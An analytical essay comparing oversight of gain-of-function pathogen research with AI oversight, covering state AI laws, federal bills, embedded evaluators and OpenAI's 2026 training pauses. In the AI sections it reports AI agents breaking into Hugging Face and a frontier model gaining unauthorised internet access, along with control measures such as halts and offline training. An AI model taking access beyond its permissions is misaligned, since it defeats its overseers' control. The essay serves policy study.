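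Brenna Doran, an infection-control consultant, asked what gap another oversight committee would fill and who would choose its members. Martonicz (2026), in *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?*, quotes her as saying that existing safeguards already support safe science. The EcoHealth grant is an example of the gap, since it was not sent for special review under those safeguards. Her question about the members is harder to answer. Federal funding agencies will set up the body, and the president's office has the final say over how every agency carries out the policy, so a committee independent of scientists could end up depending on the White House.

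### The missing guidance

Agencies could have settled much of this by telling institutions how they would apply the definitions. The policy gave them 90 days to set up the review body, until October 18, and 120 days to issue guidance, until November 17. (Its introduction allows 180 days for guidance, which would run to mid-January 2027, but NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter deadline.)

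The NIH appears to have missed the November date. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, included an NIH notice from November 16 but still had the July policy on its watchlist for future changes and advised readers to keep monitoring agencies for guidance. Other agencies may have issued their guidance. In August, the NIH had also proposed broader biosafety rules in its *Request for Comment* (2026). These would cover even privately funded work at any institution that takes NIH money, but they are a separate draft and do not explain the ban.

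The NIH will not process the projects it flagged until both the guidance and the review body exist, so experiments it suspended in July 2025 had been waiting for 16 months, whether or not they were dangerous. In practice the government has been stricter than its written policy, under which doubtful cases at least get a review.

### Did resistance bring the ban?

Scientists did resist outside oversight. In 2014 Vincent Racaniello said his group's website would tell people "we don't agree with the fact that we need a risk-benefit" assessment, and in 2023 many researchers objected to the board's wider rules. But the dates do not support a simple link between this resistance and the ban. Trump's first administration ended a funding pause in 2017, and his second imposed one in 2025. Virologists had accepted more outside review by then, so their resistance cannot explain the reversal. The obvious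 difference is the pandemic, which Trump's health officials blamed on research.

The tighter rules of 2024 did not protect the field either. Perhaps they came too late, and a similar policy in 2017 would have lasted. A single case can't test that, and the best available comparison doesn't settle it. In the 1970s biologists paused their recombinant DNA experiments and then worked under NIH guidelines, which have lasted for nearly 50 years without a ban. That fits the claim that accepting modest rules early prevents blunt ones later. But recombinant DNA research was never widely blamed for a catastrophe, as gain-of-function research was after Covid-19 emerged in Wuhan, so its history can't show whether early rules would have protected a field that was.

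A narrower lesson, which is easier to defend, is that independent review before a crisis can help officials answer critics during one. In a crisis, critics look for whatever the rules left out, and in 2020 they found a grant that no special reviewer had examined. If an independent review had been on the public record, officials would have had a better answer to the charge that nobody had checked. The review would not have satisfied people who thought the grant caused the pandemic, and if the reviewers had approved the grant, critics would have attacked them too.

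### AI laws and bills

Like virology in 2014, AI has had embarrassing lapses but no catastrophe. Legislators have moved faster this time. California's SB 53 had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so some outside oversight of AI came before the first serious incidents.

The table lists the main state laws and federal proposals. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) describes the state requirements, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (the law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026) explains the audits. Transformer compared the federal proposals in December.

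| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, whistleblower protections, incident reports within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Published frameworks, critical incident reports within 72 hours, fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar to the other state laws, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |
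| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Bill in Congress | Federal evaluations and power to block dangerous models, but no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Bill in Congress | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for harm to third parties, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

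All three federal proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, leave stronger state laws in place, and let the government block dangerous models. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start until 18 months after it passed, which is a long time in a field where a model can be out of date within a year.

The state laws are about as modest as outside oversight can be. They mostly require a developer to write down its safety plans and report its failures, and they leave the decision to release a model with the company. If the claim about resistance is right, developers should welcome these laws. But their support would be weak evidence for the claim, because complying costs a company with billions in revenue very little. The federal proposals are a better test because any of them could stop a product from going on sale.

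### Evaluators inside the companies

The companies have also given outsiders access, though no law requires it. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff members access similar to its own employees', and compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

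OpenAI described a similar arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). It has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

METR can publish far more than the committee that reviewed pathogen research under the 2017 framework. But unlike bank examiners, who answer to a regulator, METR works at Anthropic by invitation, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be tactful. Redactions are a smaller worry if evaluators mark them, because readers can then ask what is missing. Limits on scope are harder to detect, because a report on one model cannot reveal a problem in another that the evaluator never examined.

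The pauses of 2026 were voluntary too. On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good results, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). From September 20 to October 1, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

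These pauses were short and had a definite purpose, whereas the 2014 pathogen pause lasted three years and stopped some low-risk flu projects. A company knows its own systems well enough to stop the right work and fix a particular fault. But OpenAI also decided when the fault was fixed, and it had a commercial reason to restart early because competitors were still training their models. The government had no such reason to restart virology early. If an embedded assessor had to confirm that the new controls worked before training resumed, outsiders would not have to take OpenAI's word for it.

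### Which AI measures answer a failure in pathogen oversight

The clearest failure in the gain-of-function controversy was that laboratories reported few of their accidents, so biologists argued for years about accident rates. Compulsory incident reporting addresses this, and the deadlines in California and New York should give AI a better record of incidents, provided that companies also report failures that harm no one outside the company.

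The EcoHealth grant went without special review because the NIH chose which grants to refer. The published safety frameworks have a similar weakness, because each developer writes its own. Illinois's audits could correct this if the auditors can choose what to inspect. Government evaluators inside the companies could too, and unlike METR they would not need an invitation. The audit power in the 2026 pathogen policy is a useful model because it lets reviewers check cases that a scientist has declared harmless.

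State AI laws apply to developers regardless of who funds them, which avoids a gap in the pathogen policies, which have always depended on federal grants. But the AI laws reserve their heaviest duties for companies with large revenues. This spares start-ups, but it also means a small company or a foreign laboratory could build a dangerous system while having few or no duties under these laws. Revenue is an imperfect guide to danger, as was the official definition of dangerous research that let EcoHealth's grant escape special review.

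State laws are harder to undo than the 2024 pathogen policy, which a new president replaced just as it was due to take effect. A company could end its agreements with evaluators without asking a legislature, so writing those agreements into law would make them more likely to survive a change of management or an unfavorable report.

Slow or unpredictable review did much to turn working virologists against oversight, and no AI measure yet deals with it. Senator Schiff's bill would run the greatest risk of repeating this problem. If officials took two years to review a model, as they did with the coronavirus proposal, their decision would come long after it was useful, and developers would have good reason to call the process a ban. A deadline like the 90-day one in the 2026 pathogen policy would help if the government had enough qualified reviewers to meet it.

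Other measures have no counterpart in the pathogen dispute, so its history isn't evidence for or against them. Limits on how fast capabilities grow respond to the fear that AI could improve faster than people can learn to control it, and the dispute over ferret experiments involved no similar fear. OpenAI's 35-second halt relies on a company's control over the computers that run its models, and health officials have no such control over a virus that has left the laboratory.
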